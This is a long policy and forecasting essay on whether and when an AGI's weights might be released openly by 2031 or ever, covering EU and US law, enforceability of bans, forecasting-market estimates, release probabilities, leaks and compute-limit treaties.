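An AGI would almost certainly count as a systemic risk. The Act would not forbid its publication outright, but a provider would find it hard to meet the duty to reduce risks with safeguards that users can remove. The provider would have to show that the model was acceptably safe without its refusals, or that it had no dangerous abilities at all. OpenAI tried to show that gpt-oss was acceptably safe without its refusals, and could do so because the model was too weak to cross OpenAI's own danger threshold.

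Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can recall a hosted model by switching it off, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

The Act applies when a provider offers a model on the EU market, so some developers may exclude Europe. For example, Meta's licences for some Llama models that process images give no rights to companies and individuals based in the EU. An AGI published on similar terms would still reach Europe within hours because some people would ignore the licence. European businesses that obey it would lose access.

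### Are weights protected speech?

An American ban on publishing a model's weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The outcome is uncertain because no American court of last resort has decided whether weights count as speech.

The most helpful precedent for publishers concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code could be speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that it required people to get official permission before speaking. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger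 v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

Weights differ from source code in ways that may affect whether the First Amendment protects their publication. Programmers write code partly to explain ideas to one another, but an algorithm sets the weights, and nobody can read them as text. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 Lawfare essay, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, that publishers have no blanket protection.

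Publishers can answer that people can't read the data in a music file either, yet the law protects the music. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work, so publishing them can communicate scientific knowledge. This argument is stronger for a university that shares a small model with a paper than for a company that releases a commercial product. But a court would find it awkward to protect one file and not the other.

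Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted the program's function. Courts generally allow such a law if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing systems shown to be capable of helping novices make biological weapons would have a good chance of meeting that standard. A ban on every model above a certain size would be less likely to meet it, because it would cover many harmless models.

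The president might also need Congress to authorize a ban. The main law on economic emergencies does not let the president block the import or export of "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that limit when they stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. The Supreme Court later upheld a narrower TikTok law that Congress had passed on national-security grounds. Courts would probably be more likely to uphold an AGI ban if Congress wrote it and test results supported it, but a developer could upload the model in a few hours, before either was ready.

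### Could a ban work?

Once a developer has published its weights, a ban would arrive too late for many users. K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights fit on one large hard drive. Someone with a connection of one gigabit per second could download them in just over three hours:

1.4 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 11,200 seconds

In May 2013, the American group Defense Distributed posted the design files for a plastic pistol online. Within days, the State Department ordered the group to remove them, but Forbes reported that people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and other sites went on sharing them. AI model weights are much larger, and the biggest models need expensive hardware to run, so fewer people would have working copies at first. But one intact copy in a country that does not enforce a ban on sharing them would be enough to supply everyone else.

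#### Hosting companies and chips

Governments could still make a published AGI harder to use. They could order download sites to delete the files and require companies that rent out computing power to refuse customers who run the model. Most businesses and casual users would comply because they depend on these services. People who wanted the model badly enough could find a host abroad or use their own chips. Like restrictive licences, these measures would hurt legitimate users most.

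Governments that control chips have less power over who runs a model than over who trains one. Running K3 takes about 16 chips, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary business use, whereas a government can find a large training project through its electricity use, purchases and staff. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This has probably slowed Chinese developers, but they have still published models only months behind the frontier.

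#### Stopping the developer

The developer is the easiest party to control because few companies are near the frontier and governments know who they are. Before any copy left the company, officials could require notice during training, test the finished model and forbid its publication. They could also threaten the company's managers with prosecution or cut off its access to chips and customers.

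Moving abroad might not free a company from such control. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI-agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the sale and had it reversed. According to ChinaTalk, the draft catalogue would let Beijing use export controls to block similar deals in future. A ban backed by such pressure could stop a company's management from publishing an AGI, though it might not stop an employee or a hacker who had copied the weights.

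A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to publish. If the United States forbade its companies to release an AGI while China kept granting automatic licences, the first open AGI would probably come from China, and Americans could download it. A Chinese ban would have a similar weakness if American or European developers were close behind. Governments could prevent publication for long only if all those with capable developers wanted to at the same time and trusted each other to enforce the ban. They have more reason to agree to restrict a system that can attack their own infrastructure than to restrict today's models, but a country whose developers are falling behind may still prefer a public release.

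## Could it happen within five years?

General-purpose AI has already been released openly, but an open release of professional-level AGI by the end of 2031 is possible but unlikely. No government had banned the open release of AGI by early December 2026, so a release by then depends first on whether anyone builds AGI in time. Forecasts of when that will happen range from 2028 to 2050, largely because forecasters use different tests for AGI.

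There seems to be no public forecast that directly addresses when someone will publish the weights of an AGI. A few questions on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, come close. One, *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible to everyone?*, would count a system that people could use only through an app. On another, traders give a 67 per cent chance that AGI will come from a company that sells access to its models, but such a company could also publish weights. A third, *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?*, would count an AGI that someone made from a weaker open model for $100,000 or less, whether or not they shared it. An estimate for open AGI therefore has to combine forecasts of AGI with evidence about what would follow.

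### When forecasters expect AGI

#### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two long-running questions on AGI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), requires a single system that can pass a fairly simple Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The system must also solve language puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

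Between July 2025 and late July 2026, the median forecast for this system moved 15 months later, from May 2027 to August 2028. This happened even though models improved quickly that year, probably because the question combines an odd set of tests. Developers have little commercial reason to make one system pass all four, so the question could stay unresolved long after the abilities exist.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), also requires a single system to meet all its criteria. According to the rules reproduced in Manifold's question of the same title, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine. It must also answer exam questions across many subjects, solve programming problems and, given a suitable robot body,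 assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

The median for the harder Metaculus question moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to July 2032 that August. In October 2025 it was June 2033, according to the page for the easier question (Anthony, 2020). It then moved slightly earlier, to September 2032 in March 2026 (Longterm Wiki, *Metaculus AGI Question*), and was October 2032 in July.

The harder question is closer to professional-level AGI but doesn't match it exactly. Its tests include building a model car, which an office worker doesn't need to do, so professional-level AGI could arrive first. But a system could also pass every test and still be unreliable on a month-long assignment. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the system that settles the question won't deserve to be called AGI, though only seven people had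 traded.

#### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update moved its dates only slightly earlier.

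The August update bases its preferred method on "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20:

doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25

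4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Two other methods, one based on the length of tasks AI can complete and one on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Engineers at Anthropic put theirs at about 4 in an April survey, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, citing a study by METR, a research group that tests AI on long tasks. If uplift starts at 1.04 and his other two numbers stay the same, the automated coder would take about 44 months and arrive in spring 2030, still within the five-year window.

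These dates assume that AI progresses as fast as technically possible and that governments do not intervene to slow it down. The forecasters also adjust the model's output using their own judgement. Brendan Halstead, one of the three, lowered the model's estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 per cent. An automated coder would still fall short of research-level AGI, because choosing which experiments to run takes more than programming.

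#### The Forecasting Research Institute

The latest dates for AGI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is stricter than that of professional-level AGI, which only has to match professionals across most non-physical work.

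The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by their 25 per cent gives a rough overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039, and the chance by 2031 must be lower.

The panel may be too cautious. Its median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent success would be those that take a human expert 3 hours 24 minutes. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. However, the panel could be wrong about a software benchmark and still be right that AI will take decades to master every office job.

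80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five types of expert forecast and found that every group had brought its dates forward in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini found a more basic problem, overconfidence, when he asked his readers roughly 30 questions about AI's future. Half of the questions in Carlini (2024), *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked for a range that readers were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right whatever happened. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reported similar overconfidence on every question.

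### Adding the lag to the date

The simplest way to estimate when open AGI will arrive is to take a forecast for AGI and add the time open models need to catch up. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026. That figure suits the easier Metaculus question, because the question and the lag estimate are both based on short tests. For the stronger definitions of AGI, it is better to add six to twelve months, the lag suggested by tests of longer and broader work.

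| What counts as AGI | Median forecast | Lag added | Open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Already exists | None | Already published |
| Weakly general AI | August 2028 | 4 months | December 2028 |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 | 6 to 12 months | End of 2028 to mid-2029 |
| First general AI system | October 2032 | 6 to 12 months | April to October 2033 |
| The expert panel's AGI | 2050 | 6 to 12 months | 2050 or 2051 |

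The choice of definition changes the estimated date by more than 20 years, while the lag adds at most a year. The median forecast for Metaculus's harder question falls outside the five-year window even without the lag.

The estimated date for the automated coder needs a further adjustment, because its developer would use it internally before selling it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, and puts the equivalent delay for Anthropic's Mythos at about 114 days. Delays of that length would push an open automated coder to between spring 2029 and early 2030.

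A median date of 2033 in the table also leaves a substantial chance that an AGI will exist early enough for an open model to follow by December 2031. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave the harder question a 25 per cent chance of resolving by October 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by June 2033. The closed system would have to go on sale by December 2030 if the open model trails it by twelve months, or by June 2031 if it trails by six. If the probability rises evenly between the two Metaculus dates, the chances of meeting those deadlines are 37 and 39 per cent. The median has since moved eight months earlier, so 40 per cent is a fair round figure.

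In other respects the method makes an early open release look too likely. It assumes that trailing developers will be as close behind an AGI as they are behind today's leading models, and that those who catch up will release their model openly. The track record of earlier forecasts about open models is mostly evidence about the first assumption.

### How earlier forecasts about open models turned out

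Some of the most confident predictions about open models have been wrong, in both directions. In October 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote, "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." The Manifold prediction market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* was set to resolve yes if open models were clearly more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones at the end of 2025. It resolved no.

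In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in a widely read essay, *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), that the gap between proprietary and open models would widen greatly because leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. A follow-up assessment, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded this prediction "wrong" in June 2026 because open models were only three to six months behind. One of its two examples, Qwen 3.7 Max, was a poor choice, since Alibaba did not publish the weights of any Max model until that August. But the other, DeepSeek V4, supports the grade.

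A commenter objected that open models were still far behind the frontier and that investors clearly favoured proprietary ones. The assessment's author, who used AI to write much of it, accepted that closed developers may still have a lasting commercial advantage, but argued that a lag of a few months shows open models have not faded. The author would reconsider the verdict if the lag exceeded about 18 months for two consecutive generations of models, or if open models proved to depend largely on distillation and closed developers found a lasting way to block it.

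Forecasts on Metaculus had a better record, though the questions were easier. The question *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4...* had a deadline at the end of 2026 but resolved yes about two years early. The final forecast of 99 per cent is weak evidence of foresight, because users can update their forecasts until a question closes. A related question by RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) was whether an open-source model would be at the frontier on the first day of each year. It resolved no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled it for 2026.

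#### Carlini's two-year delay

Carlini also asked how long open models would take to match the best closed ones in 2027 and 2030. He wrote in 2024 that the delay had been about two years ever since GPT-2, and gave the time from GPT-4 to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Under his rule of counting from public release, that delay was only 16 months, from March 2023 to July 2024. It was nearly 24 months if counted from when OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

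In spring 2026, traders on Manifold's copy of the 2027 question expected a delay of 9.3 months, and those on its copy of the 2030 question expected 21.6 months. These markets had two and five traders respectively, so they are very weak evidence. If the delay did grow to 21.6 months, a closed AGI would have to go on sale by about February 2030 for an open one to follow within the five-year window.

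#### A gap that opens and closes

The gap also changes over time, which a single average doesn't show. According to yaroslavvb, it has ranged from 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, to 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cloutier and colleagues think it moves in cycles, widening when a closed developer finds a new approach and narrowing as others work out what it did.

One analysis divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the closed models that began each era. In the first era, open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the second, they took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the third, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. The catch-up time has roughly halved from each era to the next.

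If the first AGI came from a new approach, it would open a fourth era, and the gap would be widest just after its release. If the gap halved again, open models would still catch up within a few months. But three eras are few to base a trend on, and the measurements come from benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own combined score, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. Professional-level AGI would have to perform well in that kind of practical use.

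Past experience therefore points more to a lag of months than to one of years. It is weaker evidence that the lag would stay this short once AI speeds up its owner's research, because no closed developer has yet pulled ahead of the others in that way.

#### The open models missing from AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues described such a runaway lead in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. A critical blog post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, faults the scenario for using the term "open source" only once, in passing, and never mentioning open models. In the story, a closed model in February 2028 can plan the creation of "mirror life", an artificial organism that could destroy the biosphere. The critic assumed that open models lag closed ones by about a year and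 asked why nobody in the story could download a model with the same ability in February 2029.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a minor laboratory might release the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028, though he thought this was far from guaranteed given the obvious risks. He argued that the leading systems would by then be so far ahead that they could detect most people who tried to misuse the open model and limit the damage from the rest. He stressed that he was not confident in any of this. He also said that his team had had little space to cover the issue.

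The critic asked for research showing that a model one year behind would be irrelevant. Kokotajlo could cite only his own group's work on how quickly AI would improve once it automated research, so his reply is only as strong as that forecast. In its August update, the group estimated that real progress had been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. It also found that the scenario was roughly right in predicting that China would be about six months behind in mid-2026.

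The critic's case has also weakened, because it relied partly on Meta's strong commitment to open release, and Meta has since launched a closed flagship model. Neither side considers an open release impossible. They disagree mainly about whether it would still matter if it came a year after the closed version.

### Multiplying the four conditions

A fuller method gives a probability to each of the four conditions for an unrestricted release and multiplies them. Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold:

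P(release by December 2031) = P(AGI exists in time) × P(a willing developer has it) × P(the authorities allow it) × P(no restriction that matters remains)

A pessimist might choose 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, which multiply to 1.5 per cent, while an optimist might choose 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, which multiply to about 40 per cent. These numbers illustrate the calculation and are not forecasts.

The next table changes one factor at a time, raising it to the optimist's value in the low case or lowering it to the pessimist's value in the high case.

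| Condition | Low and high values | Low case (1.5%) becomes | High case (40%) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists in time | 0.2 and 0.8 | 6.0% | 10% |
| A willing developer has it | 0.5 and 0.9 | 2.7% | 22% |
| The authorities allow it | 0.3 and 0.7 | 3.5% | 17% |
| No important restriction remains | 0.5 and 0.8 | 2.4% | 25% |

The estimate of whether AGI will exist changes the result most, by a factor of four in either direction, because it has the widest range. The forecasts justify that range. Permission comes second, with a factor of about 2.3.

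#### Choosing better values

The evidence narrows some of these ranges. Users can remove nearly every restriction from published weights, so 0.95 is more realistic for the last factor than 0.5 or 0.8.

Willingness is harder to judge. It depends mostly on later developers, because the first would probably keep an AGI closed. Later developers need time to match a closed AGI and publish their own. They would have almost four years if the closed one went on sale in January 2028, but only 11 months if it went on sale in January 2031.

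The number of followers also matters, because one release is enough. If three developers caught up in time and each independently had a 30 per cent chance of publishing, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Their decisions would not be independent, since the same market conditions or frightening incident could sway all three. A value of 0.5 allows for this correlation and for the possibility that nobody catches up in time.

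The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected this to take longer argued that companies' voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

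That figure is not the chance that governments would block an open AGI, because delaying one closed model in one country would be enough to count. It also leaves out China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open models. On a more direct Metaculus question, ten forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance in October 2024 that a new US law would put tighter rules on powerful open models than on closed ones before 2028. Several governments would have to act to block every willing developer, so 0.7 seems reasonable for permission. It would be much lower if Beijing decided to keep Chinese AGI at home and Chinese companies were the only ones willing to publish.

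With these values, the last three factors multiply to about 0.33. The result then depends on which forecast supplies the first factor:

| Forecast used | Chance that it exists in time | Chance of an unrestricted release by December 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| The expert panel's AGI | At most about 0.1 | At most about 3% |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | About 0.4 | About 13% |
| Automated coder (Halstead) | About 0.64 | About 21% |

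The first row assumes that the panel's estimate of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 means 10 per cent or less by early 2031. The last row is an interpolation between Halstead's figures for 2030 and 2035. It is probably too high, because his forecast leaves out deliberate slowdowns and because a company could use an automated coder to extend its lead instead of publishing the coder.

The middle row is the best available guide for professional-level AGI, and it suggests a chance of roughly one in eight. Doubling the lag to two years would lower that figure, and a cheap training method that anyone could copy would raise it. Research-level AGI must be less likely than an automated coder to exist by 2031 because it requires more, and its owner would have the strongest reasons to keep it. Its chance of unrestricted release within five years is probably a few per cent at most.

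## Could it be that it never happens?

An open release of AGI by the end of 2031 is unlikely, but that doesn't mean it will never happen. "Never" can mean that the first AGI will stay closed for good, or that nobody will ever publish a system as capable as that one. The first can be true without the second. For example, OpenAI has kept GPT-3's weights private since 2020, but anyone has been able to download BLOOM, a comparable model, since 2022.

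The first AGI could plausibly stay closed. Most leading developers already keep their flagship models private, and an AGI would give them more reason to do so. But AGI will never be released openly only if every company, government and research group that ever has one withholds it for as long as such systems exist, even after it becomes outdated. An AGI that looks alarming in 2035 may be badly out of date by 2045, when its owner has little left to protect and defenders have much stronger systems. Releasing it then would no longer break Moonshot's rule against extending the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability.

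### The falling cost of a fixed capability

More developers will be able to build an AGI as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two results of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead. Large companies therefore tend to reach a new ability first, and smaller ones later.

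The cost of training AI to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Training an image-recognition program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) cites a count of 29 organisations that had by then trained models using more computing power than GPT-3.

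Cheaper chips explain part of the fall. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Better training methods explain the rest, and estimates of how fast these improve vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a factor of about 3.5 a year from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. That estimate covers post-training as well as pre-training, but one step of the calculation relies on only two families of models.

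Two other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same ability at different dates. Its estimates range from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and the researchers consider the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks only at the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and finds a fall of 16 to 60 times a year. That is probably too high, because newer models are more often tuned to the tests. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI, and fast progress strengthens its case for acting early.

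| Source | Yearly fall in computing needed | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 4 to 10 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | About 3.5 times | 5.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | About 10 times | 3 years |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 1.7 to 2.5 years |

If the first AGI cost $10 billion to train, a thousandfold fall in cost would bring that down to $10 million, which many companies and some universities could pay. On these estimates, that would take between two and ten years, and cheaper chips would shorten the wait. All of these figures are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

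Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the extrapolated efficiency gains to two changes: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, which most language models now use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more computing in large training runs than in small ones, so a group with a few hundred chips may have to wait much longer than the table implies.

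### One release is enough

As more developers get an AGI, it becomes more likely that one of them will publish it, even if most think this would be a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked in the late 1970s, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Staff at a small American magazine, *The Progressive*, thought that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

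In the basic model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if their own estimate of the action's value is positive. The estimates contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the true value of acting is −1, and each person estimates it with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each person has a 16 per cent chance of getting the sign wrong. The chance that someone acts is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. The most optimistic person decides for everybody, so a mistake becomes more likely as the group grows, even if everyone in it is careful and well-meaning.

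Developers with an AGI would differ from the people in this model in two ways. They would have money and prestige to gain, which makes each of them more likely to publish. They would also see many of the same test results, so their errors would overlap, making it less likely that one would choose to publish when the others would not.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position defer more to the group, but they acknowledge the objection that much historical progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this objection, arguing that acting alone has usually turned out well. If so, there is less reason to fear an open release, but a release is just as likely.

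#### Twenty years of restraint

A developer that decides against publishing this year can change its mind next year. If each of *n* developers has the same yearly chance *p* of publishing, and they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes in *T* years is:

P(no release) = (1 − p)ⁿᵀ

| Developers with an AGI | Yearly chance that each publishes | Chance of no release in 20 years |
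|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | About 2% |
| 3 | 1% | About 55% |
| 10 | 0.1% | About 82% |

These chances are illustrative. The second row also assumes that the number of developers stays at three, which is doubtful if training keeps getting cheaper. If one more developer joined each year, the chance of no release in 20 years would fall from 55 per cent to about 8 per cent.

Even the third row doesn't mean that a release would never happen. If ten developers each had a 0.1 per cent chance of publishing every year, the chance that none of them published within a century would be only 37 per cent. Any constant yearly chance, however small, makes a release almost certain eventually. The yearly chance has to keep shrinking for there to be a real probability that a release never happens. If the chance of a release by anyone started at 10 per cent a year and halved every year, the chance that nobody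 ever published would be about 81 per cent.

#### When developers don't decide independently

The formula exaggerates the chance of a release if one event can hold back every developer at once. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a shared law cuts the yearly chance for each of ten developers to 0.1 per cent, and a 60 per cent chance that no such law comes and each stays at 2 per cent. The chance of no release in 20 years is then:

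0.4 × 82% + 0.6 × 2% ≈ 34%

With the average yearly chance of release, 1.24 per cent, the original formula would give only an 8 per cent chance that open release never happens. Most of the overall chance of "never" therefore depends on a common cause, such as a law or a frightening accident, and little of it on many separate acts of restraint.

The companies most likely to release AGI openly are all subject to the Chinese government. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports from July 2026 that China's Ministry of Commerce was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about limiting the transfer of weights abroad. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft export rules that followed as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing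 so now.

American regulators can act just as suddenly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order against foreign access to two Anthropic models. The company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off worldwide, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. But one of them was back within three weeks, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. For an order to prevent open release of AGI permanently, no later government could lift it.

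An event that affects many developers at once could also make a release more likely. For example, a government losing an AI race might press its companies to publish their models to reduce the value of its rival's lead.

### Leaks and theft

An AGI could become public without its developer choosing to release it, as Meta's first LLaMA model did when it leaked in 2023. The owner of an AGI would share it with far fewer people than Meta did, so the LLaMA leak is weak evidence of how soon an AGI would leak. But a leak would probably be hard to reverse, since Meta tried to have the copies of LLaMA removed and failed.

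*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why even a company that shares its weights with nobody has many copies to guard. Companies train a model across many chips, each holding all or part of it, and save intermediate versions. Someone could also extract weights from a chip by measuring signals such as its power use. For the same reasons, a company that deleted an AGI could not prove to anyone else that every copy was gone.

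Leaks can matter as much as decisions to publish. If three developers each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of publishing, there would be a 55 per cent chance that the weights stayed private for 20 years. Adding a separate 1 per cent yearly chance of a public leak at each developer would lower that to 30 per cent.

Theft is less likely than a leak to make the weights public. Pilz and colleagues think the likely thieves are competitors, governments and major terrorist groups, most of whom would want to keep a stolen AGI for themselves. But a theft would add another holder who might leak or publish the weights. After a public leak, law-abiding businesses would have no licence to use the model, but everyone else would have much the same freedom as after a deliberate release.

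### What could prevent it permanently

If nobody is ever to publish an AGI, something must keep preventing it even as governments, owners and technologies change. The main candidates are an international limit on training, a ban after a disaster, and an early AGI that its owner uses to stop others.

#### A limit on computing power

Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so the aim of a lasting limit would be to stop anyone from building an AGI.

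Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, find existing AI chips, track new ones, and monitor how their owners use them. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Controlling the chips is practical for now because they are expensive and specialised, a few factories make nearly all of the best ones, and most of them sit in large data centres.

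Better algorithms would gradually undermine the limit. If an AGI first took a thousand times the computing the treaty allowed, the table above implies that someone could train one legally after two to ten years. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as methods improve, but each reduction would bring more people under the rules. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that controls on a fixed level of ability would eventually have to reach small groups and perhaps individual citizens.

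Whether algorithms would improve that much under a limit is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that most progress has favoured very large training runs, so abilities might stop improving if nobody could use more computing power. A permanent limit could then work without an ever wider search for chips. But the paper also allows that researchers under a long-term limit might focus on getting more out of small runs. Nobody with the resources of a leading company has yet had to do that.

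A treaty would also have to stop companies from splitting a large training run across many small sites, and inspectors would have to check military data centres and secret research programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite their deep distrust of each other. But a nuclear programme is harder to hide than research into algorithms, which needs no special building. Barnett rates a refusal to accept inspections as reversible, but further algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

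Forecasters expect little progress towards such a treaty soon. In November 2025, 68 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave a 4 per cent chance that by the end of 2030 the United States and China would sign a formal, verifiable agreement limiting AGI.

#### Could small groups get around it?

The question *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* bears on how long control of chips might last. The $100,000 limit on training costs doesn't include earlier experiments, but the group training the AGI would have to use hardware that individuals can buy, not rented cloud computing.

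In November 2025, thirteen Metaculus forecasters gave this a 5 per cent chance, while eleven Manifold traders gave it 56 per cent. Neither group is large enough to settle the matter. Different assumptions about how fast training costs fall could explain such a wide disagreement. Bringing a $10 billion training run down to $100,000 takes about ten and a half years if costs fall threefold a year, but five years if they fall tenfold. If the first AGI arrived in 2033, only the faster rate would bring the cost down to $100,000 by the 2040 deadline.

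The low forecast is mild evidence that governments could keep hobbyists from getting an AGI until 2040. It provides little evidence about companies that can spend $10 million, and none about the decades after 2040. The rules also cancel the question if someone uses an advanced AI to prevent small groups from building an AGI, so neither figure includes that possibility.

#### A ban after a disaster

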